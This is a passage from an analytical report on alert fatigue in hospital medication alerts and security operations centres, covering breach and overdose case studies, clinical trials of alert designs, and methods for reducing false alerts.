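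If the hospital with 5,085 alerts switched off a random half of them, about 2,540 would remain, about 45 of them real. If doctors had been ignoring alerts because they were overloaded, they would respond to a larger share of those that remained. If they had been ignoring alerts because they distrusted the software, their response rate would stay the same, because precision would still be 1.8%. In both cases, about 45 dangerous orders would go through with no warning.

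If the hospital instead removed 2,500 false alerts and kept every real one, precision would rise to 3.5%. Overload and distrust both predict some improvement, though it might be small under distrust, since 96.5% of the alerts would still be false. Desensitised doctors might not respond any better to an alert they had already seen hundreds of times. To reach them, the hospital would have to change how the alert looks or retire it for a while, but neither change would restore the trust of a doctor who had concluded that the alert was usually wrong.

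Most hospitals that try to fix their alerts remove the ones that seem least useful. This lowers the number of alerts, raises precision and often cuts repeats, so a better response afterwards cannot be attributed to any one of these changes. The acceptance rate can also rise without any change in behaviour, because removing alerts that people rarely accept raises the average for the rest. In one study listed in *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a hospital suppressed interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The acceptance rate rose from 2.1% of 19,217 alerts to 3.9% of 4,461, but the number of accepted alerts fell from about 400 to about 170.

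A hospital could avoid this mistake by tracking only the alerts it kept and comparing how often people accepted them before and after the change. A rise would mean that people were responding differently. To separate overload from distrust, the hospital would also have to change the number of alerts without changing their precision, or the reverse. For example, it could limit how many alerts some doctors see in one visit and add patient data to the alert rules for others.

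Distrust may also take time to reverse. Doctors who dismiss every alert unread are unlikely to notice that the rules have improved. The doctors in Newton's study who distrusted alerts in general might keep ignoring a good alert because of their experience with bad ones. If a hospital fixes its rules and sees no change within a month, low precision may still have been the problem.

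## What happened when real warnings were missed?

Missed warnings have let thieves copy millions of people's records and let a hospital give a boy about 39 times the right dose of an antibiotic. False alerts probably contributed to some of these cases, but none of the best-documented ones proves that false alerts had caused fatigue. Those cases also involved understaffing, confusing screens, or uncertainty about who should respond.

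### Target, November and December 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. The best-known account of the missed alerts is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the committee's majority staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses. It gives this order of events.

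| Date (2013) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| 15–28 November | They install card-stealing malware on a small number of cash registers |
| About 28 November | Target's Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Most registers now have the malware. The attackers install a second program on the same server to move the card data out, and Target's FireEye detection system raises urgent alerts |
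| 2–3 December | The attackers update the second program twice, which sets off more FireEye alerts, and card data starts to leave the network |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department contacts Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |
| 19 December | Target tells the public |

The malware on the registers copied card data from memory, where it was briefly unencrypted. The second program sent the data through other servers to machines outside the company. Over two weeks the thieves took 11 gigabytes, moving it only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among Target's daytime traffic.

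The FireEye alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", which meant little more than "malicious program" and did not identify a known malware family that an analyst could look up. But the software had also reportedly decoded the addresses of the servers where the thieves were storing the stolen data, so anyone who opened the alert's details could have found a reason to worry.

FireEye could also delete malware automatically, but Target was not using that feature. According to *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, two people who had audited FireEye's role said that Target's security team had turned it off before the attack. Experts told Reuters that most FireEye customers did the same, because the software sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt email and web traffic. Automatic deletion makes each false alert more disruptive,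 so turning it off was defensible, but it meant that nothing would happen to the malware unless a person responded.

#### Did false alerts make Target's staff ignore the real ones?

The Senate Commerce Committee's staff report on Target, which people often cite as the standard example of alert fatigue, raises fatigue only as a possibility. In one sentence, it says that staff could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system frequently raised alarms. Nobody has published how many alerts Target received a day or how many of them were false. The report's account of the FireEye alerts comes from one Bloomberg Businessweek article. Its executive summary says that Target "appears to have failed" to respond, while the main text says outright that the security team did not react to the alarms. The committee's press release, *Rockefeller*, says that Target "possibly failed" to use its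 opportunities.

When the Businessweek article appeared, Target told Reuters that its team had looked at a small part of the intruders' activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, the staff misjudged the alerts rather than overlooking them, perhaps because they had learned to distrust such alerts, because "malware.binary" looked routine, or because they misread the evidence. The chief financial officer, John Mulligan, testified to Congress that Target had layers of protection, including firewalls and intrusion detection, and had been certified in September 2013 as meeting the card industry's security standard.

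The attack also succeeded for reasons unrelated to the alerts. The contractor reportedly relied on a free version of an anti-malware program that did not scan in real time. Target seldom required two-factor authentication from small contractors like this one. Its network apparently did not separate the contractors' billing system from the registers, and the thieves may have used a default account name in management software to move between them. Target's servers could send files to a server in Russia, which a list of approved destinations would have prevented. Visa had published two warnings that year about this type of malware, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Target's own security staff had raised concerns about the registers.

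*Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a Businessweek passage claiming that a prompt response would have stopped the theft, because the first alerts came before any card data had left the network. But by then the attackers had been inside for 18 days and had malware on most of the registers. If an analyst had only deleted one program from one server, the attackers could have installed it again. To stop them, the analyst would have had to find out how the program got there and trace it back to the registers within about two days, before the data began to leave.

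Schneier, a security specialist, blamed Target's incident response procedures and disclosed that his new company sold software for incident response. One reader objected that outsiders were guessing and that a flood of alerts would make the failure understandable.

Neiman Marcus, a chain of luxury department stores, had a similar breach in 2013. Dissent reports that the hackers set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored because they took them for false positives. This account fits learned distrust better than anything published about Target does. However, it is a one-sentence summary of press coverage, and the total of 60,000 means little without the number of other alarms over the same period.

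### Capita, March 2023

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had powers to demand documents, gives a much more detailed account of a later breach. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes how an attacker stole data on 6,656,037 people from Capita, a British company that runs pension schemes and other services for many organisations.

At 07:52 on 22 March 2023, a Capita employee's device downloaded a malicious file, probably without the employee noticing. At 08:00, the company's detection software raised a "high" alert, the second most serious of four levels. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, and at about 08:50 the SOC received a further notice that it was missing this target. At 12:21, the attacker logged on with an administrator account that controlled much of the network. The next afternoon, the software detected malware decrypting passwords saved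 in browsers on the same device. The SOC isolated the device at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours after the first alert.

The alert was clearly labelled in plain English, with phrases such as "Credential Access" and "Privilege Escalation". It identified the device and referred the analyst to a written procedure. But the ICO found fault with its priority, saying the software should have raised the alert to the top level after detecting Qakbot and Cobalt Strike, two tools that often precede ransomware.

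Capita often had one SOC analyst per shift, while the ICO considered three typical for a company of its size. The SOC answered 26% of high alerts on time in November 2022, 23% in December, 19% in January, 29% in February and 25% in March. In January 2023, Capita approved an internal request for more funding made in September 2022. By early 2024 it had more than doubled its number of analysts.

Capita argued that the SOC was dealing with many more alerts than usual, and the ICO found this partly true. In the first three weeks of March, the SOC received about 22% more alerts a day than the average for the comparison period, and twice as many high alerts. But it had answered a smaller share of high alerts on time in December and January, when there were fewer of them. No top-priority alert was open on the morning of 22 March to draw the analyst away.

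This rebuts the argument about a sudden surge, but one analyst may have had too many alerts in each of those months. The notice holds the company responsible for that and contains no finding that false alerts had dulled anyone's judgement. It also does not establish whether an analyst saw this alert and put it off or had not yet reached it, in which case the delay was not alert fatigue.

Capita also disputed the length of the delay. It said its software had stopped the malicious process at once, and that the SOC could not immediately remove the laptop from the network and had raised a ticket instead. The ICO noted that Capita had not mentioned this in its earlier answers, and found that the process had still run long enough to download the other tools.

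The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or at least within four, would probably have contained the attack. The first known use of the administrator account came 4 hours and 21 minutes after the alert, which supports this conclusion. The late response was also incomplete. The written procedure called for checking how far the attack had spread, but the ICO could not establish that anyone had done so when the laptop was isolated. The attacker kept the administrator account and began copying data on 29 March, almost five days after the laptop was isolated. Ransomware followed on 31 March.

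As at Target, the missed alert was only one of the failures. Capita had weak controls on administrator accounts, which its own security tests had identified by August 2022. The ICO first proposed fines totalling £45 million. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) says that Capita then admitted liability and agreed to pay £14 million without appealing.

### Medibank, August to October 2022

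A similar case against Medibank, a large Australian health insurer, is undecided. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, set out its allegations in its *Concise Statement* (2024), filed in the Federal Court.

According to the OAIC, a contractor's employee saved his Medibank passwords in a browser on his work computer, and the browser copied them to his personal computer. Malware on the personal computer stole them around 7 August 2022. One password opened an administrator account with access to most or all of Medibank's systems. The attacker could use it to log in remotely because Medibank did not require a second proof of identity.

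On about 24 and 25 August, Medibank's detection software raised several alerts about the intruder and sent them to a security team email address. The OAIC alleges that neither Medibank nor its outside security provider properly triaged or escalated these alerts, and that both mishandled later ones. Over the next seven weeks the attacker copied about 520 gigabytes of data, including health claims. Medibank's team triaged a serious alert on 11 October and called in outside investigators, one of whom noticed the suspicious transfers on 16 October. The attacker later published some of the data, and the OAIC says the breach exposed about 9.7 million people to harm.

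If the allegations are right, the weak point was the handoff from the software to a person. An email to a shared address does not make any particular analyst responsible for it, and here two organisations could each have expected the other to act. Junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues described the same problem with alerts sent to a whole team. The steps that the OAIC considers reasonable fit this reading, and include a first review of every alert, written escalation rules, regular checks on the reviewers' work, and contracts that specify who does what. Medibank had 13 full-time security staff at the time, but the document does not include the number of alerts they received.

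The regulator's case was still pending in October 2025 (Dieckmann, Weiss and colleagues, 2025, *Landmark privacy penalty*). Customers have also brought a class action, and the judge expects that trial to last at least four weeks (Maguire, 2026, *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027*).

### The San Francisco overdose, July 2013

The best-known case in medicine involves trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic from the opening example, which hospitals often call by its brand name, Septra. Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and bowel inflammation, was in a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that his evening medicines should have included a single dose of Septra,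 but he received 38½ pills. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UCSF, traced the error in a series of articles and in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

The overdose began with an order form that accepted doses in either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A young doctor typed 160, the number of milligrams in one pill, while the form was set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, a little under 39 kilograms. It raised an overdose alert, and the doctor overrode it.

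The order then went to a pharmacist, Benjamin Chan. The Digital Doctor's *The Pharmacist* says that a pharmacist had to approve every order for a child before it could reach a nurse. The software alerted him as well, and he too let the order through. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), the people checking the order saw that the number was right but did not notice that the unit was wrong. Wachter told the journalists that a paper order would have given the number of pills.

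A robot then packed the pills, which reached the ward in sealed packets with barcodes. Nicholas Carr, who writes about automation, argues on his blog Rough Type that a pharmacist or technician filling the order by hand would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

The nurse doubted the number of pills but did not interrupt a busy colleague to ask, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). She scanned the barcode instead, and the system confirmed the dose. A barcode check compares the packet with the order, so it will confirm any wrong order that the pharmacy has filled correctly. The boy took the pills. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) reports that he complained of numbness and tingling all over his body just after midnight on 27 July, and that the symptoms were worse two hours later. He had a seizure,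 and he survived.

The software had detected the error twice, and both times a person let the order stand. Whether alert fatigue was the reason is harder to establish. Headlines on Wachter's series, *The Overdose* (2015), emphasised ignored alerts and "alarm fatigue". Carr lists fatigue as one of many causes, along with distraction and complexity. According to The Hospitalist, people kept the wrong dose because "everyone trusted the EHR", the electronic health record. In WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Wachter likewise said that people defer to the technology.

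Both explanations can be true, because the alerts and the order came from the same system. The doctor and the pharmacist gave the alerts too little weight, while the nurse trusted the confirmed order too much. Human factors researchers would describe this as low compliance combined with high reliance. Fewer useless alerts might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, but not the nurse, who never saw the overdose alerts and needed an easy way to question an order that looked wrong.

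Wachter did not blame any of them. In an extract published by Longreads, he uses the psychologist James Reason's model, in which harm occurs when an error passes through gaps in several layers of defence. He thinks closing the gaps or adding layers usually works better than trying to eliminate human error.

### How the cases differ

| Case | What happened to the alert | Best-supported cause | Evidence that false alerts wore people down |
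|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Staff looked at some of the activity and did not follow up, by the company's account | Wrong judgement, perhaps helped by a generic label | A conditional remark in the Senate report |
| Neiman Marcus | Staff took the alarms for false positives | Distrust of the alarms | Fairly direct, but only from press accounts |
| Capita | Nobody acted for 58 hours | One analyst per shift | None, though the analysts were probably overloaded |
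| Medibank (alleged) | Alerts went to an email address, and nobody triaged them properly | Unclear responsibility | None |
| San Francisco | A doctor and a pharmacist each let the order through | Confusing order form and trust in the system | Plausible, and Wachter's account includes it |

San Francisco is the only case in which the record clearly shows named individuals receiving an alert and proceeding anyway. Alert fatigue is a decline in how carefully people read alerts, and none of the five cases, including San Francisco, has a record of how carefully the same people read them earlier. Neiman Marcus and San Francisco are the most likely examples, since people there seem to have discounted correct alerts. Calling Capita and Medibank alert fatigue would misleadingly suggest that better detection rules were the remedy. At Capita, a second analyst might have helped, but a perfectly precise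 detector would not have if the only analyst on shift was still busy with other alerts.

The accounts also come from people with a stake in the explanation. A company may prefer to blame the volume of alerts, as Capita did, because that makes a slow response easier to excuse. A regulator has to show that the company breached its legal duty, so it concentrates on what managers could have done. The Capita findings deserve the most weight because the ICO checked Capita's explanation against the company's monthly response figures, and Capita admitted breaching its duties.

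### Why famous misses cannot show how often misses happen

People hear about a missed alert when serious harm follows. Investigators then search the logs, already knowing which date and machine to check, and they usually find a warning. Target's investigators found the FireEye alerts only after the Justice Department had told the company about the theft. Nobody searches the logs this way at companies where nothing went wrong.

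Suppose that 1,000 companies each leave at least one serious alert unanswered in a year, and ten of them suffer a large theft. Newspapers could accurately report that every theft followed an ignored warning, but the other 990 companies ignored warnings too. To learn whether ignoring alerts makes a theft more likely, a researcher would also need to know how many companies answered their alerts promptly and how many of those had a large theft.

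The number of famous cases does not give a miss rate. If analysts missed ten warnings of real attacks in a year, that would be half of them if they had received 20, but one in 1,000 if they had received 10,000. The news coverage might be the same in both cases, because a theft that an analyst prevents seldom makes the news. There may also be many more misses than anyone knows about, since a thief who copies data quietly or a patient who recovers from a moderate overdose may never prompt an investigation.

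Knowing the outcome also makes a warning look more obvious than it was. At NCSA, scans from the intruder's address a month before the break-in looked like those that arrived every day. Businessweek thought that Target's two sets of alerts should have been impossible to miss. That may be true, but the people who made this judgement already knew which alerts mattered, and it cannot be checked without the other alerts that Target's staff saw that week.

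Capita is the only case with some of the missing figures. In the five months from November 2022, its SOC answered between 71% and 81% of high alerts late, and the ICO linked one of those late responses to the theft. Late responses were therefore normal at Capita, and for months they had no reported consequences. Each harmless delay could have made the next one seem acceptable. The figures do not give a miss rate, because the ICO's notice does not include how many of the other late alerts were real.

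## Does it help to show fewer alerts or make them harder to dismiss?

Showing fewer alerts probably helps a little if experts choose which ones to keep, but the best hospital trial changed several things at once. Making alerts harder to dismiss changes doctors' orders only when dismissing them takes substantial effort, and that can delay treatment patients need. Security teams can remove most of the alerts from their noisiest rules by rewriting those rules, and they lose less detection coverage than if they switched the rules off.

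### What a falling override rate can hide

Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 drug interaction alerts a month, and the hospital switches off 500 that doctors always overrode. The override rate falls from 90% to 80%, but doctors accept the same 100 alerts, so no patient receives different treatment.

Deleting the alerts saves the doctors about 42 minutes a month in total, assuming each alert takes five seconds. That is a gain if the deleted alerts were worthless, but doctors always overriding them does not prove that they were. In Seoul, doctors responded wrongly to more than half of the alerts that mattered for the patient. A hospital that deletes alerts based on their override rate could remove some that doctors should have heeded.

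The override rate can also fall because the software no longer lets doctors override alerts. A hard stop that nobody can get past has an override rate of zero, even if it blocks a drug the patient needs. Ray and colleagues report that Kane-Gill and colleagues still count a decrease in override rates as one measure of an alert's value.

A better measure is one that can be tracked whether or not an alert appears, such as how often patients receive two drugs that are dangerous together. Researchers in the Netherlands used such a measure in the largest test of showing fewer alerts.

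### Fewer alerts in nine Dutch intensive care units

*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for the trial. Dutch hospitals mostly take their interaction rules from a national database that pharmacists originally wrote for patients outside hospital. Many of its warnings matter less in intensive care, where staff watch patients continuously and can catch a problem early. The researchers therefore asked a panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists which interactions mattered there. The panel listed drug combinations that doctors should always avoid or that required monitoring beyond what the unit did anyway. The software then showed alerts only for the interactions on that list.

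The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually gets the new system but at different times. All nine units began with their existing arrangements, and each month one more switched to the tailored alerts, in an order that an independent researcher had randomised. The researchers could then compare months with and without the new alerts, both within a unit and between units. They chose this design because an ordinary trial would have meant taking alerts away from units that already used them, which they considered unethical.

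Changes over time can bias a stepped-wedge trial, because most of the early data come from the old system and most of the later data from the new one. If doctors across the country had become more careful that year for some other reason, the improvement could be wrongly attributed to the new alerts. The researchers thought this risk was small over ten months and planned to adjust for it if necessary.

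The results, published in 2024, covered 9,887 patients. Patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations under the tailored alerts, compared with 35.6 under the previous arrangements, a raw difference of 26%. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), so more than half of the raw difference came from something other than the alerts. The researchers had planned the trial around a 20% reduction.

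According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, patients also had shorter stays in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations. Monitoring matters because a patient sometimes needs both drugs.

#### Cutting alerts or introducing them?

Before the trial, five of the nine units had used interaction alerts for four to six years, and the new system gave them fewer alerts. The other four units had no interaction alerts, so the new system gave them more. The 12% is an average over both groups, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from removing useless alerts.

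If the units were the same size and the change had no effect in the five, a fall of about 27% in the other four would produce the same average. A fall that large is plausible, because Bakker and colleagues cite an earlier review in which software for preventing interactions reduced them by 15% to 29%. The average could also come from a fall of about 22% in the five units and none in the four. Testing the effect of cutting alerts would require looking at the five units alone.

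Every unit also received two reports before the software change comparing its interactions with those of the other units, and a researcher visited to train the doctors. Either could have made doctors more careful for a while. But the five units kept their warnings about duplicate orders and any interaction alerts that the panel had not assessed, so the trial may understate the effect of cutting more alerts.

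The trial shows that nine hospitals could adopt a short list of alerts chosen by experts and have fewer dangerous drug combinations. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers published two lists, one of combinations that need an alert in intensive care and one of combinations that do not, so that other units don't have to repeat the work. A general ward should not simply copy the second list, because the panel assumed the close monitoring that only intensive care provides.

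### Making drug alerts harder to dismiss

The strongest test of an alert that is harder to dismiss is the trial on warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole that ended early because of delayed treatment. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, considered the interaction between these drugs one of very few with a proven effect on patients. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either standard practice or a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, this blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

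The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the hard-stop group's alerts would have had the desired response, so the hard stop changed roughly 85 orders.

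The hard stop delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because its members thought the hard stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

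Whether one delay for every 21 or so changed orders is acceptable depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled. The main result cannot show this because it counts orders rather than bleeds. It may also overstate the alert's benefit, since an order would have counted as a desired response even if the doctor gave up at the block and the patient went without a necessary drug for a day. In 83 of the 194 cases, clinicians made the effort to get past the block, which suggests that many of them had a reason.

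The two hospitals later settled on having a pharmacist call the doctor to discuss whether to change the prescription. About 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, which Strom says is sometimes the right treatment, for example for people with HIV.

#### Asking for a reason

A milder approach is to make doctors respond before they can continue. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this for prescriptions combining warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as ibuprofen, which also increase the risk of bleeding. The trial involved 1,963 clinicians and ran partly at the same time as the hard-stop trial. According to the trial registration, as reproduced by Veeva, the new alert asked prescribers to give a reason for overriding it, while the control group saw an ordinary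 message box.

Clinicians who had to respond dropped the order after 114 of 464 alerts (25%), while those who saw the ordinary alert dropped it after 154 of 560 (28%). The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the alert that required a response (confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). A modest benefit is still possible, but it would be far smaller than the hard stop's.

The two trials probably had different results because their alerts took different amounts of effort to get past. Picking a reason takes a few seconds, and a doctor who has already decided to continue can do it without reconsidering. But the trials also involved different drugs, and the control groups gave the desired response to 28% of alerts in one trial and 13.5% in the other. Neither trial compared a block with a request for a reason on the same drug pair.

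At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors needed a password, not just a reason, to override drug interaction alerts. They had to get it from a pharmacist, who told them in detail why the combination was a problem, according to the researchers' explanation quoted in *Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?* Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) found in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that doctors still overrode the alerts at a high rate.

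Those doctors must have noticed the alerts, because they went ahead after hearing a pharmacist's objection. They either had good reasons or disagreed about the risk. A stronger barrier can only help with such orders by making doctors give up on treatment they believe in. Nasuhara and colleagues instead suggest silencing an alert for a time once a doctor has overridden it for the same drugs and patient.

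### Ranking alerts and sending some to pharmacists

Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity so that doctors can see at once which ones matter. The best-known evidence comes from Paterno and colleagues, who compared two hospitals using data from 2004. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, their main result was that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 34% at the hospital that did not.

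A hard stop would produce a rate of exactly 100%. If the top level in Paterno's comparison was a hard stop, as it was in the Harvard system, the figure shows that doctors obeyed a block, but it is little evidence of whether ranking made them pay more attention. The two hospitals may also have differed in many other ways.

Ranking alerts does less well in a wider set of studies. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies of how often prescribers accepted software advice by changing an order. They excluded hard stops to see what prescribers did when they were free to choose. Acceptance did not appear to rise when alerts were ranked, offered a shortcut such as a button that lowers the dose, or required a reason. It did appear to rise when the alert went to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber.

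For their main comparison, Hussain and colleagues used 22 studies that had checked patients' charts for a change in the order. Prescribers accepted an average of 38.7% of the advice when a pop-up interrupted them, and 61.6% when the advice reached them in some other way. Fifteen of the 22 systems used pop-ups. Of the other seven, four sent alerts to pharmacists, two sent prescribers a fax or letter, and one waited for the prescriber to ask for a check.

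Seven systems is a small sample, and their advice differed from that of the pop-ups. The ones that used pharmacists covered matters such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where the advice is often to adjust a prescription rather than abandon it. Doctors may find that kind of advice easier to accept, whoever gives it.

The researchers excluded studies that only counted clicks in the alert box, because counting clicks and checking patients' charts give very different results. Three studies used both methods, and their acceptance rates were 26%, 40% and 18% by clicks but 41%, 66% and 47% by charts. Many doctors dismiss an alert and then lower the dose a few minutes later, which a click count misses. But a chart cannot show whether they would have lowered the dose anyway. In Seoul, checking the charts lowered the acceptance rate, because doctors had re-entered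 orders they had dropped.

#### What the pharmacist adds

Hussain and colleagues suggest that the pharmacists succeeded because they are more polite than an on-screen alert, doctors are used to consulting them about medicines, and they leave out advice that does not fit the patient. Figures from a large teaching hospital support the last explanation. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers there overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts the software raised for very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations.

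Pharmacists raised only the few cases they thought mattered, so doctors had more reason to agree with them than with the software. The roughly sevenfold difference in acceptance therefore doesn't show that doctors trust pharmacists' advice seven times as much. For every 1,000 overrides they reviewed, pharmacists made 32 recommendations and doctors changed about 25 prescriptions, or one for every 40 reviews. Whether that is worth a pharmacist's time depends on how serious those 25 cases were.

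Better rules could have spared the pharmacists much of this work. Nearly half of the alerts (49.8%) concerned one pair of anticoagulant types. The software also looked too far back for drugs that might interact, so it could warn about a drug the patient had already stopped.

Pharmacists can also have too many alerts. Drug Topics (2026) reports a survey in which more than 80% of hospitals had a separate alert system for pharmacists. Pharmacists gave these systems' drug allergy checks a median satisfaction score of only 2.5, and their checks for drugs unsuited to a patient's disease a score of 2, often because they considered the alerts irrelevant or had already dealt with the issue. If a hospital sends its doctors' useless alerts to the pharmacy without filtering them, pharmacists may just ignore them instead.

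### Rewriting noisy security rules

Security teams usually deal with a noisy rule by disabling it. In *Ruling the Unruly*, researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology tested whether rewriting such rules works better. They used about 30 million alerts that a commercial SOC's network sensors had raised for two customers over 390 days. The SOC reported 42 incidents to those customers in that time, counting only cases where at least one step of an attack had succeeded.

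A few rules produced most of the alerts. About 80% of the rules that raised any alerts raised fewer than one a day. The researchers examined 54 of the noisiest rules, worked out how each could have been more precise, and checked their conclusions with two experienced rule writers. The table shows the four kinds of change meant to reduce noise, each with an example and its drawback.

| Change | Example | What the SOC may lose |
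|---|---|---|
| Look for the attack itself, not for something that often accompanies it | Instead of the name of a scanning tool, match the test message it sends for one particular weakness | Scans for other weaknesses |
| Alert only if the attack succeeds | Alert on a request for a server's administrator page only if the server grants it | Early warning from failed attempts |
| Limit repeats | Raise at most one alert a minute for each source address | Little, if the SOC keeps separate traffic logs |
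| Add exceptions | Ignore requests containing a label that only a certain harmless program uses | Attackers who learn of the exception and copy the label |

Failed attacks can matter, because a machine inside the network that tries to break into another is probably already under an attacker's control. The researchers recommend keeping alerts on failed attacks that come from inside the network, and on attacks so dangerous that the team wants to know about every attempt.

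They also compared 182 rules in groups that detect similar threats. Among rules for the Log4j flaw, those that limited repeat alerts raised about 99% fewer false alerts than those that did not, and those that alerted only on successful attacks raised 36% fewer. That group had only nine rules, so the percentages are uncertain. In three of the groups, rules that matched a broader range of attacks raised more false alerts, as Axelsson would have expected. The researchers estimated that 96% of the rules in two widely used collections did not limit repeat alerts.

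An analyst at the SOC rewrote some of the noisiest rules, and the researchers ran the old and new versions for 27 days. The new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts, a 98% reduction, or about 6,200 fewer a day. This is a cleaner comparison than most hospital studies can offer, because changes in network traffic over time could not have caused the difference. The reduction in work would be smaller, since many of the eliminated alerts were repeats that an analyst could have closed together.

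The researchers then checked whether the new rules still caught attacks by running both sets of rules on a public collection of recorded traffic with labelled attacks. The old rules raised 669 alerts and the new ones raised 52. The new rules missed only a failed attempt to guess a password and some scans that had found nothing, which the researchers had meant to exclude.

That check is weaker evidence than the alert count, because recorded attacks are few and do not adapt. The live test was also unlikely to reveal a lost detection. At a rate of 42 incidents in 390 days, one would expect about three during the 27-day test, and most of those would have triggered rules that the analyst had not changed.

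### When a silenced rule would have caught an attack

If a team disables a rule, an attack that only this rule would have caught produces no alert. The queue is shorter, so disabling the rule looks like an improvement by every figure that a SOC usually reports. The team finds out about the attack only if someone notices it another way.

In the Eindhoven data, 10 of the 42 incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, and many SOCs routinely disable old rules. One of these rules, from 2014, looked for the machine-generated web addresses that the Zeus malware used to contact its operators. It had raised very few false alerts, and it caught an infection by different malware that used the same technique. Another four incidents triggered only rules that were at most a week old. A SOC that disabled its old rules and was slow to install new ones would have missed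 a third of the incidents.

A rule's age is a poor reason to disable it, and a year without a real detection is not much better. If a rule catches one attack every three years on average, the chance that it catches none in a given year is about 72%, so even a useful rule like this will produce only false alerts in most years.

If that rule raises 20 false alerts a day and each takes ten minutes, the team spends about 3,650 hours for every attack it catches. Few teams have that much time, so most would disable the rule and miss the attack. If they could rewrite it to cut its alerts by 98% and still catch the attack, they would spend 73 hours. But a small SOC with two or three people on shift may never find time to rewrite it.

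Instead of disabling a rule, the Eindhoven SOC could also class it as "informational", as it did with about 9,000 of its 290,000 rules. These rules still record what they match, but analysts do not have to investigate each alert. They consult the records when another alert gives them a reason to look. Informational rules will not stop an attack by themselves, but their records can help show when a known attack began and which machines it reached.

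Switching off an alarm can be disastrous outside computing too. Hussain and colleagues mention a 1997 plane crash that happened after air traffic staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it was so often false. They also report that hospitals find it hard to justify disabling drug alerts, partly because patient safety groups such as the Leapfrog Group press them to keep them. That pressure protects patients from the removal of useful alerts, but it also preserves alerts that doctors no longer read.

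## Can software decide which alerts people see?

Software can close most false alerts before anyone sees them. At one security company it closed 61% of alerts over six months, including about 1.4% of those that analysts would have investigated. That error rate is measured against the analysts' judgement, which may be wrong, and software that learns from their decisions also learns their mistakes.

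A second-stage filter is a program that scores alerts after a detector has raised them. It uses each alert's content, its context (such as which machine it concerns) and how people handled similar earlier alerts. Depending on the score, it closes the alert, ranks it or passes it to a person. Manual suppression silences a whole type of alert, whereas a filter can close 99 alerts of one type and pass on the hundredth because it names an account involved in an attack the day before.

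### What a filter gains and loses

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real, and a filter closes 95% of the false alerts and 3% of the real ones. That leaves about 518 alerts a day, of which 499 are false. Precision rises from 0.2% to about 3.7%. The filter also closes an average of 0.6 real alerts a day, or about 220 a year, before anyone sees them.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many real alerts the team would miss without the filter. Ten analysts who spend ten minutes on each alert can open about 480 a day. If they picked at random from the unfiltered queue, they would see about one of the 20 real alerts. With the filter, they would see about 18. A team that sorts its queue well would gain less. A team large enough to open all 10,000 alerts would save a lot of time with the filter but miss 0.6 real alerts a day.

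The closed alerts include one real alert for about every 15,800 false ones. By the break-even formula, closing them is better on average unless a missed attack is more than 15,800 times as bad as a needless check. But as with a detector, the team should set the threshold by the alerts closest to it rather than by this average. According to Ndichu and colleagues, production systems typically allow a filter to close less than 2% of real alerts and remove as many false ones as they can within that limit.

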